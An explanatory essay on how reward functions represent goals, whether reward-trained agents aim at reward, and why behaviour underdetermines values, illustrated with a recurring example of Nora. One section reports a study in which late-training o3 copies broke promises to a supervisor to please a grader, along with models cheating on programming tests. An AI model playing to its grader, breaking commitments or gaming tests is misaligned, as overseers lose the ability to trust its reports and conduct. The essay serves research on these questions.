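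Representing such preferences takes more than one number. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that people who satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, choose as if they were comparing lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words. The first number decides, and the second matters only if the first numbers are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to rewards that arrive over time, and show that two numbers are enough when there is one infinitely bad outcome. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side of a map because the other side is safer. If it starts where both sides are equally safe, it goes for the higher reward.

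Few people live by strict priorities of this kind. Nora takes a tiny risk of a fatal crash when she drives to her father's house. If she put her own survival strictly first, she would stay at home whenever that was safer by even one chance in a billion, and she would consider his loneliness only when the risks were exactly equal. Parents who say that nothing could justify risking a child's life still drive their children to the cinema. Continuity therefore seems to fit how people behave better than what they say about safety.

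### When the past matters

The last axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is the one that Bowling and colleagues added. Let A and B be two possible futures, and t an experience that comes before either of them. In terms of utilities, the axiom is:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Experience t multiplies the difference in value between the two futures by γ(t), which is the same for every pair of futures. This can shrink the difference but cannot reverse their order. If γ(t) is 1, the difference stays the same, and if γ(t) is 0, nothing that happens after t matters.

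A dull train journey at the start of a holiday is consistent with the axiom, because it doesn't change whether you would rather go to Rome or Oslo. A trip to Rome last month might well change that preference, which would violate the axiom. Promises and debts of gratitude can also conflict with it, since they make what we want to do next depend on what has already happened.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple abstract example of a violation, which we can restate in terms of meals. Sam wants a treat at exactly one meal a day, lunch or dinner, and doesn't mind which. Suppose each meal is rewarded separately. Lunch earns a with a treat and b without, while dinner earns c with a treat and d without. These values already include any discounting.

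| Plan | What Sam thinks of it | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| treat at lunch only | good | a + d |
| treat at dinner only | good | b + c |
| treat at both | bad | a + c |
| treat at neither | bad | b + d |

The two good plans together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two bad plans. So whatever the four numbers are, the good plans can't both earn more than each of the bad ones. If every treat earns 1 and going without earns 0, having two treats earns the most. If a and d are 1 and b and c are 0, a treat just at lunch earns 2, the most of any plan, but a treat just at dinner earns 0, the least.

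Sam's preferences violate the axiom because a treat at lunch reverses their order. Sam would rather have a treat at dinner if there was none at lunch, but would rather not if there was. Many ordinary goals have the same structure. Someone may be happy to wear brown shoes or black ones, but not one of each. Abel and colleagues give the example of a traveller on a grid who may choose any of four directions but must then keep to it. No reward based only on the traveller's position and next move makes those four policies better than all the others.

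To find out how common such goals are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. For each set, they checked whether any reward function would make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every type of environment, some sets had no such reward function, so the problem is not confined to specially constructed examples. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because people don't choose their goals at random, these results are little help in estimating how often human goals have this problem.

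People may also care about what they would do in situations that never occur. Suppose Nora wants to be someone who would shelter a refugee, although no refugee ever comes to her door. Her life may be identical to that of a woman who would turn the refugee away, so no reward for what happens can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that a person is indifferent between policies that lead to the same histories. That is reasonable when specifying a task for a machine, but it leaves out the concern many of us have for our own character.

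### Adding memory

We can fix Sam's case by adding memory to the state, so that the state at dinner includes whether Sam had a treat at lunch. Dinner then earns 1 if Sam has a treat at exactly one of the two meals, and 0 otherwise. Both good plans now earn 1 and both bad plans earn 0.

A reward that takes account of the past can also express some attitudes to risk. Imagine a freelancer who earns either nothing or £1,000 in the first month, by luck, and can then choose between an unpaid job and one that pays £1,000 for the second. If she dislikes an uncertain income enough, she will take the paid job only after a month without pay, so that her total is always £1,000. A reward can make this the best policy if it takes account of last month's pay, but not if it depends only on this month's.

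If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are sufficient without the fifth. The reward for each new experience is then the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far:

r(t after h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

Suppose the utility of Nora's history goes from 0 to 3, then to 2, then to 7. The rewards are the changes in utility, 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. This works for any utility function, because each utility in between is added once and subtracted once.

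However, such a reward measures how good a situation is in itself only if we count a person's entire past as part of the situation. It may also be impossible to compute. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory can't keep a complete history, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to try to learn rewards based on whole histories. If Nora chooses between two actions every Sunday, more than four thousand trillion histories are possible after one year.

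Abel and colleagues also proved that a goal may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both. A reward learned in one environment may therefore be wrong when circumstances change, as when Nora's father moves to a nursing home, even if the person's goal stays the same.

### A reward that fits anything

If we let a reward depend on more things, it is easier to find one that fits a person's behaviour, but we learn less from finding it. At the extreme, we can give a person +1 whenever they do what they actually do in that situation, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, their actual behaviour has a return of 10, and any departure from it has a lower return. This method works equally well for Nora, for a sister who never visits, and for anyone else. *Reward is enough* acknowledges that a reward chosen for the purpose can in principle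 produce any behaviour, but its own hypothesis is meant to be much stronger.

This does not contradict the result about Sam's meals, because reproducing Sam's behaviour is easier than expressing Sam's goal. A reward of +1 for whatever Sam does can pick out one plan, such as having a treat at lunch only, but Sam's goal was for two plans to be equally good and the other two to be worse.

A reward of +1 for whatever someone does fits any fixed behaviour, so it doesn't explain why they behave that way. If Nora had gone hiking, we would have given the +1 to hiking. A hedonist who finds a hidden pleasure behind every action has the same problem. The table of Nora's Sundays is more informative because it implies a prediction that could turn out to be false, namely that she would go hiking if someone else kept her father company.

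Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour for a related reason. If a goal is just a policy, an agent that has the goal has nothing left to work out except how to carry out the policy, whereas an agent with a goal normally still has to work out how to achieve it.

Goals can also be combined in a way that behaviour can't. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece off to one side, so it makes a detour to collect both. In a separate situation, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece on the other side, so it detours that way. Averaging the two routes would send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. If we combine the goals first and then work out the route, the rat collects all three. We can't do this with a reward that merely records past behaviour, because it gives us only the routes.

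We would learn something about Nora if a fairly simple reward function, fixed in advance, kept predicting what she did as her circumstances changed. We can't learn from the theorem whether such a function exists.

### One number or a list

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and its abilities arise from maximising reward. This differs from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about which goals rewards can express. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either. Silver and colleagues also think a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

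Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that reward should be a vector, a list with one number for each objective, rather than a scalar, which is a single number.

They argue mathematically that some compromises can never win under a weighted sum. Suppose Nora rates three jobs from 0 to 10 on pay and free time. One gets 10 for pay and 0 for free time, another gets 0 and 10, and a balanced job gets 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced job always scores 4, while at least one of the extreme jobs scores 5 or more. Yet many people would choose the balanced job.

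This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single number can still rank the balanced job first. If Nora multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, that job gets 16 and the others get 0. The difficulty returns when pay and free time accumulate over many years, because the product of two lifetime totals isn't a sum of separate rewards for each year. A single reward would then need to depend on the totals so far, which is the same fix that Sam needed.

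Vamplew and colleagues also cite strict priorities, which no single number can represent. This limitation matters only for people whose preferences violate continuity.

They also argue that an agent can adapt faster if it keeps its objectives separate. It can learn about water while it is hungry and use that knowledge as soon as it becomes thirsty, much as the salt-deprived rats went straight to the salt lever. This is a strong reason to build a learner with several rewards, and perhaps to expect several in the brain. But a single number can still describe the goal of an animal like these rats, if its needs count as part of the state. Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticise the reward hypothesis, accept this.

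Silver and colleagues treat maximising a single reward as the general problem and learning from several objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because a single number is a list with one entry. That is true, but an agent with a list still needs a way to choose between, say, (3, 7) and (5, 4). If its choices satisfy the five axioms, a single reward function represents them, whatever lists it used. Lists therefore express more than a single reward only when the agent's preferences break one of the axioms.

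They do express more in that case. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that for any set of policies that involve no coin tosses, some multidimensional reward can pick out that set. For Sam, we could count treats and set two limits, at least one a day and at most one a day. Only the two good plans satisfy both, and Sam needs no memory of lunch. But if the limits apply to expected totals, as they do in the forager's case, a coin toss between two treats and none would also pass because it averages one treat a day, even though Sam wants neither outcome.

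The more persuasive arguments for lists are practical. To show how a simple reward could lead to general intelligence, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. They suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help, and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this example alarming, since an agent rewarded only for pebbles has no reason to spare anything else. They think designers will find it easier to write down several objectives than to design one number that captures them all. A self-driving car, for example, has to consider travel time, energy use and possible harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. If the car makes a bad decision, people can check the separate scores to see which trade-off went wrong.

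Separate numbers would also help someone trying to learn Nora's values. If a machine stores only that a visit is worth 3 more to her than a hike, nobody can tell how much of the 3 is for her father's company and how much is for avoiding guilt. Separate numbers would show this, provided the machine could learn them, but they would not help with anything missing from the list.

Abel and Ho treat a single reward as one of several languages for expressing goals. Others include strict priorities, logical statements about what should happen over time, and short programs that calculate a reward. These languages differ in what they can express and how easy they are to use. Researchers like Markov rewards partly because they make it easy to compute the long-run value of a policy. Some recent work covers more goals while keeping that advantage. In 2025, for example, Ávila Pires and colleagues studied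 goals such as keeping a total within a range, using agents that track the total so far.

Two ways of stating nearly the same goal can also differ in how easy they are to act on. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The second is easier to plan for, because you can start with one dish instead of listing every restaurant to avoid. Sam's goal can also be written as a reward function once we add memory, but it is easier to understand as "a treat at lunch or dinner, but not both".

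## Whether people trained by reward aim at reward

The reward function that best describes what Nora wants may be quite different from the reward that trained her. Even if her parents' praise taught her to visit ill relatives, she may no longer do it for the praise.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) proposed a test for whether an agent aims at reward. What he calls a "reward optimizer" gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. It need not have any concept of reward. We could test Nora by offering her a choice between a Sunday when her father has company but her brain registers no reward, and one when he sits alone but her brain registers as much reward as a good visit ever brought. If she reliably chose the second, and did the same with everything else she seems to care about, she would be a reward optimiser. Turner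 argues that training by reward does not usually produce such agents.

### What a reward strengthens

Turner's argument starts from what reward does to a learner. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. You may have thought that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was close, and that it was time to take out your wallet. These thoughts become more likely next time, though none of them is about reward.

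A simplified rule shows how this works:

change in a thought's strength = learning rate × reward × how active the thought was

For example, six-year-old Nora takes a drawing to her ill grandmother, and her parents praise her. We can count the praise as a reward of 2, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Nora's thought before the visit | How active it was | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Granny looks lonely | 1 | +0.2 |
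| Granny likes drawings | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Mum will praise me | 0 | 0 |

The reward affects only the size of the changes. In policy gradient algorithms, the kind Turner mainly has in mind, the reward similarly scales how much more likely the latest actions become.

If Nora had been thinking about praise all along, that thought would have gained 0.2 as well, and she would have become slightly more inclined to help to get praise. Turner accepts that this can happen, and that some people do care about reward for its own sake. He expects such motives to be weaker than others, because learners usually come to care about other things before they start to think about reward. This is a guess about the order in which motives form, and it may not hold for praise, since even a small child can learn to expect praise.

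Turner argues that learning need not eventually favour people who aim at reward, even if it favours whatever earns the most reward. Evolution, he notes, selected for leaving descendants without making that people's main aim. He also argues that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in a room, agents that seek red objects will do as well as agents that seek reward.

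That reply works only as long as the two go together. Suppose Nora's parents sometimes praised her for visits she had only pretended to make. A girl who wanted praise would have learned to pretend more often, and collected more praise than a girl who wanted her grandmother to have company. So training is more likely to produce reward-seekers when the learner can fool whoever gives the reward.

Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually learn the best policy for their reward. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on people, because they require the learner to take account of every option. A learner that met this requirement would travel across the world for cocaine if cocaine was rewarding enough, even if it had never tried any. People who have never taken a drug don't behave like this, and an agent that tried every option once would soon die.

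### How a taste for juice might form

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, an account of where human values come from. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions, formed by past rewards, that becomes active in certain situations. *Shard theory – is it true for humans?* describes their main example, in which a baby comes to value juice.

At first, a baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and gets a sip. The sweetness triggers a reward, which strengthens the grabbing, so the baby reaches for the pouch whenever it is close. One day the baby crawls across the room to the pouch and gets another sip, which strengthens crawling towards juice. As the baby learns where things are kept, it can also get juice by picturing where the pouch might be, and reward strengthens this too. The baby can now look for juice that is out of sight, and remembers juice when remembering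 it helps to get some. Reward caused each of these steps, but the baby is looking for juice rather than reward.

The same process could produce concern for other people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example in which a friend's smile triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", which makes the person more likely to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

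On this theory, a person has many shards that compete to influence each plan. A shard that favours health may steer someone away from a sweet shop before the one that favours sweets becomes active. According to shard theory, therefore, people do not maximise a single reward, although reward plays a large part in forming what they value.

*Shard theory – is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning, the kind of learning in which animals and people learn to respond to whatever has accompanied a reward. But it explains less about conscious control, as when someone on a diet notices the juice and decides to have water. It also explains too little about imitation and culture. Babies imitate others from very early on, and most of the ideas behind our long-term plans probably come from what other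 people have told or shown us. Nora may have learned to visit the sick by watching her mother do it, without any reward.

### Planning with a forecast of reward

Turner later limited his claim to algorithms that learn which actions to favour without using a model of the world to plan. But people do plan, and an agent that plans might forecast how much reward each option would bring and choose the option with the most. Such an agent seems to aim at reward by design.

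Whether people trained by reward aim at reward depends on how they evaluate the futures they imagine. Suppose Nora visits her father every Sunday, and someone offers her a pill that will give her brain the reward of a visit each week whether or not she goes. If she evaluates the future by forecasting the reward signal her brain will receive, she should take the pill. If she evaluates it by what she cares about now, she will picture her father sitting alone and refuse. Reward may have shaped her evaluations in both cases, but she is trying to get reward only in the first.

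Turner thinks the second way of evaluating explains why people don't usually want to rewire themselves for reward. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that rewiring would make them stop caring about dogs. This fits with most people saying they would refuse Nozick's experience machine, although attachment to the life they know explains part of that.

Even a simple algorithm can produce an agent that follows reward when its source changes. Suppose a program plays a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever changes occasionally. If the program can observe its recent rewards, it may learn to switch levers after a few failures, and will keep doing so after training ends. Knowing which algorithm trained an agent is therefore not enough to tell whether it pursues reward.

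People do pursue pleasure some of the time. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This shows that people care about some things mainly for how they feel, which slightly supports hedonism, though it is much less obvious that Nora would give up her father's company for the feeling of having visited him. The pizza case doesn't show that anyone wants the signal that trains them. Turner adds that pleasure and the brain's prediction errors are probably different things, and the evidence on dopamine supports him.

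### Addiction and the fear of death

Addiction shows that a strong reward can take over someone's goals. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) argues that it need not damage their ability to pursue those goals. Some people who want prescription drugs tamper with electronic medical records or go from doctor to doctor until one writes a prescription. A 1985 study found that daily heroin users consumed about $36 worth a day and paid for it through organised work, often in the heroin trade itself. The goal of this skilled planning is the drug, even though addiction looks like a case of people aiming at reward.

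Many people addicted to heroin might accept another drug with the same effects, which suggests that heroin itself is not what they ultimately want. But they could be after a feeling, or an end to the craving, rather than the reward signal. Berridge's work on "wanting" showed that the urge to take a drug can also grow while the enjoyment does not. Addiction is better evidence that reward can create a powerful new desire than that the desire is for reward. Someone who has never taken heroin, and refuses it because they foresee what it would do to them, is protecting their present desires from being changed in this way.

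A different objection is that some human motives don't seem to come from reward. People can't learn to fear death by dying, for example. A child might extend to death a fear that began with falls and burns, but this explanation is speculative. The child might instead pick up the fear from the way adults talk, but that relies on more than reward. Inborn differences matter too, since a dog that grew up with exactly Nora's experiences would not end up with Nora's values. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope accepted that genes give the brain some structure at birth, but thought this structure contains little information about behaviour.

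This objection weakens shard theory more than it weakens the claim that people don't aim at reward. If the fear of death didn't come from reward, that gives little reason to think people avoid death for the sake of reward. But it makes people a less useful guide to what reward alone would produce. If Nora cares about her father partly because of her genes and her mother's example, her caring about him doesn't show that a machine trained only by reward would come to care about its task.

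### Machines that play to their graders

Language models provide some newer evidence. After learning to predict text, many go through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training makes a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The study used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training.

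The researchers trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
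|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's behaviour depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. A similar pattern appeared in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with European law, the models increasingly followed the grader's as training went on. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The evidence comes from one training run, and the invented documents may have had side effects, but it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to its grader.

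It is not yet evidence that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or uses it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Other cases from 2025 and 2026, in which models cheated on programming tests, are even weaker evidence of a desire for reward. A model that looks for hidden tests may have learned only that this helps get tasks accepted.

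The results are evidence against a confident prediction that reward never becomes a goal. They also fit Turner's account of how it could become one. A language model is trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already represent reward in ways that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. These models are a poor guide to how people acquire their values, because a baby reaching for juice has not learned about reward from text.

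### Goals that people set themselves

So far, the reward has come from a source such as a parent, a grader or the taste of juice, rather than from the person's own choice. Gershman asks how people choose new goals for themselves. In his model, an agent picks a goal and then gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. He calls the rule for picking goals a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own state.

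The rule he proposes is to pick goals with a high expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of all the reward prediction errors that the agent can expect while pursuing the goal:

U = expected value of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …) = V − V̂

V is the total reward that pursuing the goal would actually bring, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. The sum is this simple because all the estimates except the first cancel out. So the agent picks goals that will go better than it currently estimates.

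Here are some invented numbers for goals that Nora might set herself on a free evening:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| redo an old crossword | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| play a difficult cello suite by Sunday | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| learn a simple tune | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| play the same tune after a month's practice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

She picks the simple tune, which is neither too easy nor too hard. Once she can play it reliably, she loses interest and looks for another.

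Gershman uses this to explain hedonic adaptation, the way people get used to good things. He cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were not generally happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. On his account, a goal stops attracting us once we have reached it and know what to expect. The model would also explain why people prefer pay that rises over time, even when the total is lower, since each rise improves on what came before. In a gambling experiment, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on how recent results had compared with their expectations. But these findings are mainly about enjoying pleasant surprises, which is different from choosing goals in order to be surprised.

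Expecting a pleasant surprise is also odd, because if Nora can tell that the tune will go better than she estimates, she could raise her estimate. Gershman assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the agent works out its expected errors. This makes the mathematics consistent, but Nora still needs some other way to tell where she is about to improve. He acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

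Nora's Sunday visits to her father are a further difficulty. She knows exactly how they go, so their expected prediction error is 0, yet she keeps going. Gershman allows for this by mixing value with expected prediction error, as αV + (1 − α)U, with α between 0 and 1. If the visits are worth 10 and she estimates them perfectly, an α of 0.2 leaves them worth 2. So the theory can accommodate her loyalty to her father, but only through the value term, because the visits hold no surprise for her.

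The most striking evidence that people set their own goals comes from children. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested 38 four- and five-year-olds, each in both a playful and a practical situation. In one task, some pencils on a wall were within easy reach and others were so high that the children had to jump. When the researchers asked for help getting a pencil, most children took an easy one, but when invited to play a game to get one, they tended to jump for the high ones. In another task, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child asked to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those playing followed the spiral.

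Gershman suggests that children choose such goals because the results are less predictable and tell them more about what they can do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Play* raises the possibility that made-up problems are rewarding because they give people something to think about, whether or not they learn from it. The children may also have been doing what they thought the adults expected. In a separate experiment, Chu and Schulz showed 24 children pairs of characters doing the same job, one efficiently and one not, and nearly all the children usually chose the inefficient one as the one playing. Perhaps children invited to play put in needless effort because they know that this is what play looks like.

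We therefore can't tell from the pencil experiment whether Gershman's formula is right, but it does show that a child can try to avoid effort in one situation and make it the goal a few minutes later, with the same pencils on the same wall. Adults do this too. Gershman's examples include Bruce Masters, who held the record for the most pubs visited, with 46,495.

### Two targets for value learning

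A machine meant to learn Nora's values could look for the inborn signal that trained her, which might respond to sweetness, warmth, smiles and praise, or for what she came to care about as a result, including her father. De Font-Reaulx describes a related "puzzle of reward". Whatever serves as reward in us should be simple enough to be innate, but it should also be what we are ultimately trying to achieve, and it is hard to see how one thing could be both.

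A machine that aimed to maximise Nora's inborn reward signal might praise her all Sunday while her father sat alone, whereas one that aimed at what she cares about would help her get to his house, or find him company when she was ill.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is its learned estimate of state values. This is closer to what most people mean by their values than the inborn signal is. But what a person has learned changes over time, so a method with this target must also specify whose values it means and at what age. The six-year-old with the drawing and the woman who visits her father may want quite different things, even if the same inborn signal trained them both.

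Pope thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as much like the human one as possible, since we don't fully know what human values consist of. On AXRP, he compared this to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but someone who paints a copy will also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which the photographer may not have thought to record.

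This might give a machine broadly humane values, if reward really is the main influence on what people come to value, but the machine would still have to learn what Nora wants and find out about her father. People with the same inborn signals grow up to value different things, and even parents, who have some control over their children's experiences, can't reliably predict what their children will care about.

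Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't specify whether the reward function to be inferred is a person's inborn reward signal or what she has come to care about. If Nora had already learned the best way to obtain her inborn signal, that signal would be one reward function that fits her behaviour. But she has never tried most of what might trigger it, and she would refuse some of it if offered. The reward function that best explains what she does on Sundays is therefore more likely to describe what she has come to care about, and a researcher who wants to infer the inborn signal will need evidence about how she learned.

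## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a reward function

Suppose a researcher is looking for what Nora has come to care about, not the inborn signal that trained her. Even if the researcher could watch her forever, they could not tell from her behaviour alone which reward function is hers.

In the simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning, posed by Ng and Russell, the observer knows the person's whole policy and how actions change the state, and assumes the policy is optimal. A reward function then fits if, in every state, the person's action leads to at least as much total reward as any other available action.

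A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Under it, visiting and hiking both bring Nora a total reward of 0, so she can't do better than visit. It also fits a sister who never visits. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

We can exclude the zero reward by requiring that Nora's actions be strictly better than the alternatives. Ng and Russell went further and chose the reward function that most separates the observed policy from other policies. This gives a definite answer, but it only breaks ties and adds no evidence about Nora, who might think visiting is only slightly better than hiking.

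### Rewards that fit equally well

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If we double all of Nora's rewards, or add 3 to each of them, her policies keep the same ranking. Other changes preserve her best policy but alter what she seems to care about. We can give each state any number h we like, and change the rewards as follows:

new reward = old reward + γh(next state) − h(this state)

When we add up the discounted rewards, every h except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. The return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount for every policy. Rawat and Rust trace this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

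With γ = 0.9, and with h set to −5 for "settled" and −10 for "lonely", Nora's rewards change like this:

| Father this Sunday | Nora's action | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| settled | visit | 1 | 1.5 |
| settled | hike | 4 | 0 |
| lonely | visit | −4 | 1.5 |
| lonely | hike | −1 | 0 |

If her father is settled today, always visiting has a return of 15 under the new rewards instead of 10, and always hiking has a return of 0 instead of −5. Visiting returns 15 more than hiking under both the old and the new rewards. But under the new ones, Nora gets 1.5 for a visit and nothing for a hike, whether her father is settled or lonely.

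The two reward functions predict different behaviour once circumstances change. Suppose Nora's cousin moves in with her father, so that he is settled whatever Nora does. With the old rewards she would go hiking every Sunday, because 4 is more than 1. With the new rewards she would keep visiting, and a machine that relied on the new rewards would keep driving her to her father's house.

A better statistical method can't solve this problem, because both reward functions produce the same data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this is also true for people who choose imperfectly. Different reward functions can produce the same policy because Nora's reward function has four numbers, while her policy has only two, which are how often she visits when her father is settled and how often she visits when he is lonely.

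Economists often supply the missing information by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. This can be reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story brings a reward of 0. But if an observer assumed that hiking brings Nora a reward of 0 in both states, they would arrive at the new rewards in the table, which fit her behaviour perfectly but are wrong.

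Fu and colleagues (2018) assumed instead that reward depends only on the state. They proved that their method then recovers the reward function, up to a constant, in a world where nothing happens by chance. In one of their simulations, a four-legged "ant" that had lost the use of two legs developed a new crawling gait using a reward function learned in this way. An ant whose reward depended on how its original body moved failed completely. But the assumption doesn't fit Nora, who cares how her father is and also dislikes the act of visiting him.

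For some predictions, it doesn't matter which of these reward functions is right. Suppose a longer bus journey makes every visit worse for Nora by 1. Both reward functions in the table predict that she will keep visiting, and both predict that she will stop if the journey makes visits worse by 2.

Watching Nora before and after her cousin moves in would also tell the two apart. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments reveals its rewards up to a constant. But the observer must already know how the agent's rewards lead to its choices.

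### Turning choices into numbers

People don't always do what is best by their own lights, so most methods assume Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between A and B, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this formula:

P(A) = e^(βr(A)) / (e^(βr(A)) + e^(βr(B)))

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing A, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and e is about 2.718. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never choose the worse option. When a choice has later consequences, the total expected reward can replace r.

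To get from choices back to rewards, we rearrange the formula:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

Suppose Nora picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. Her odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. How much more reward she gets from tea therefore depends on β:

| Assumed β | Reward for tea minus reward for coffee |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 |
| 2 | about 0.5 |
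| −1 | about −1 |

All three rows predict the same choices because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the gap in reward. If β is the same for everything Nora does, changing it from 1 to 2 makes little difference, since this only changes the scale of her rewards. But differences in β matter if she chooses some things more carefully than others. Suppose she also chooses one flat over another 73 per cent of the time. If β is 2 for flats and 0.5 for drinks, the reward gap is 0.5 for the flats and 2 for the drinks, but an observer who assumed the same β for both would conclude that the gaps were equal.

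If β is −1, Nora prefers coffee but usually chooses tea. We would find this very hard to believe of anyone, but we can't rule it out from her choices of drink.

The formula also leaves open why Nora sometimes has coffee. When Ramachandran and Amir used it to infer rewards, they treated such choices as errors. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. Perhaps the coffee smelled especially good that morning. A machine that took the coffees for mistakes might bring her tea every day, even though she had wanted each of those coffees.

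Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for choices that are, on average, within some distance of the best, and by assuming as little else about them as possible. That is a sensible starting point if we know nothing about how someone goes wrong, but it still assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer could learn without any such assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how a person pursues what they want, including their biases. Boltzmann rationality with a particular β is one possible planner.

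They then gave the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy, so that there is nothing left to learn by watching. For Nora, let the policy be to visit every Sunday. These pairs all produce it:

| Planner | Reward function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| perfectly rational: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else | visit |
| perfectly anti-rational: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else | visit |
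| indifferent: visit, whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | visit |

The rational planner uses the trivial reward function that fits any behaviour. The anti-rational planner reverses both the reward function and the way Nora pursues it, so the changes cancel out. The indifferent planner would fit Nora's behaviour with any other reward function too, including one on which she wants her father to suffer.

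Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this, we can take any policy and define a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

A machine in this position can't even guarantee low regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what the person does.

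Armstrong also argues that examining a person's brain wouldn't reveal their reward function. In a separate essay, Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. Even though we know the agent's entire program, the switch could stand for brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from social obligations that kept it from doing what it wanted, or a change in what gives it pleasure. Under each interpretation, the agent has a different reward function.

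A human brain has much more structure than this agent, and some of that structure may be good evidence of what a person wants. But we would have to decide which parts to treat as evidence. Berridge's experiments show that this can be difficult, because the signal that makes an addict reach for a drug is separate from the one that makes the drug pleasant.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. This principle does not rule out the contrived pairs in the table because, surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that those pairs are also simple.

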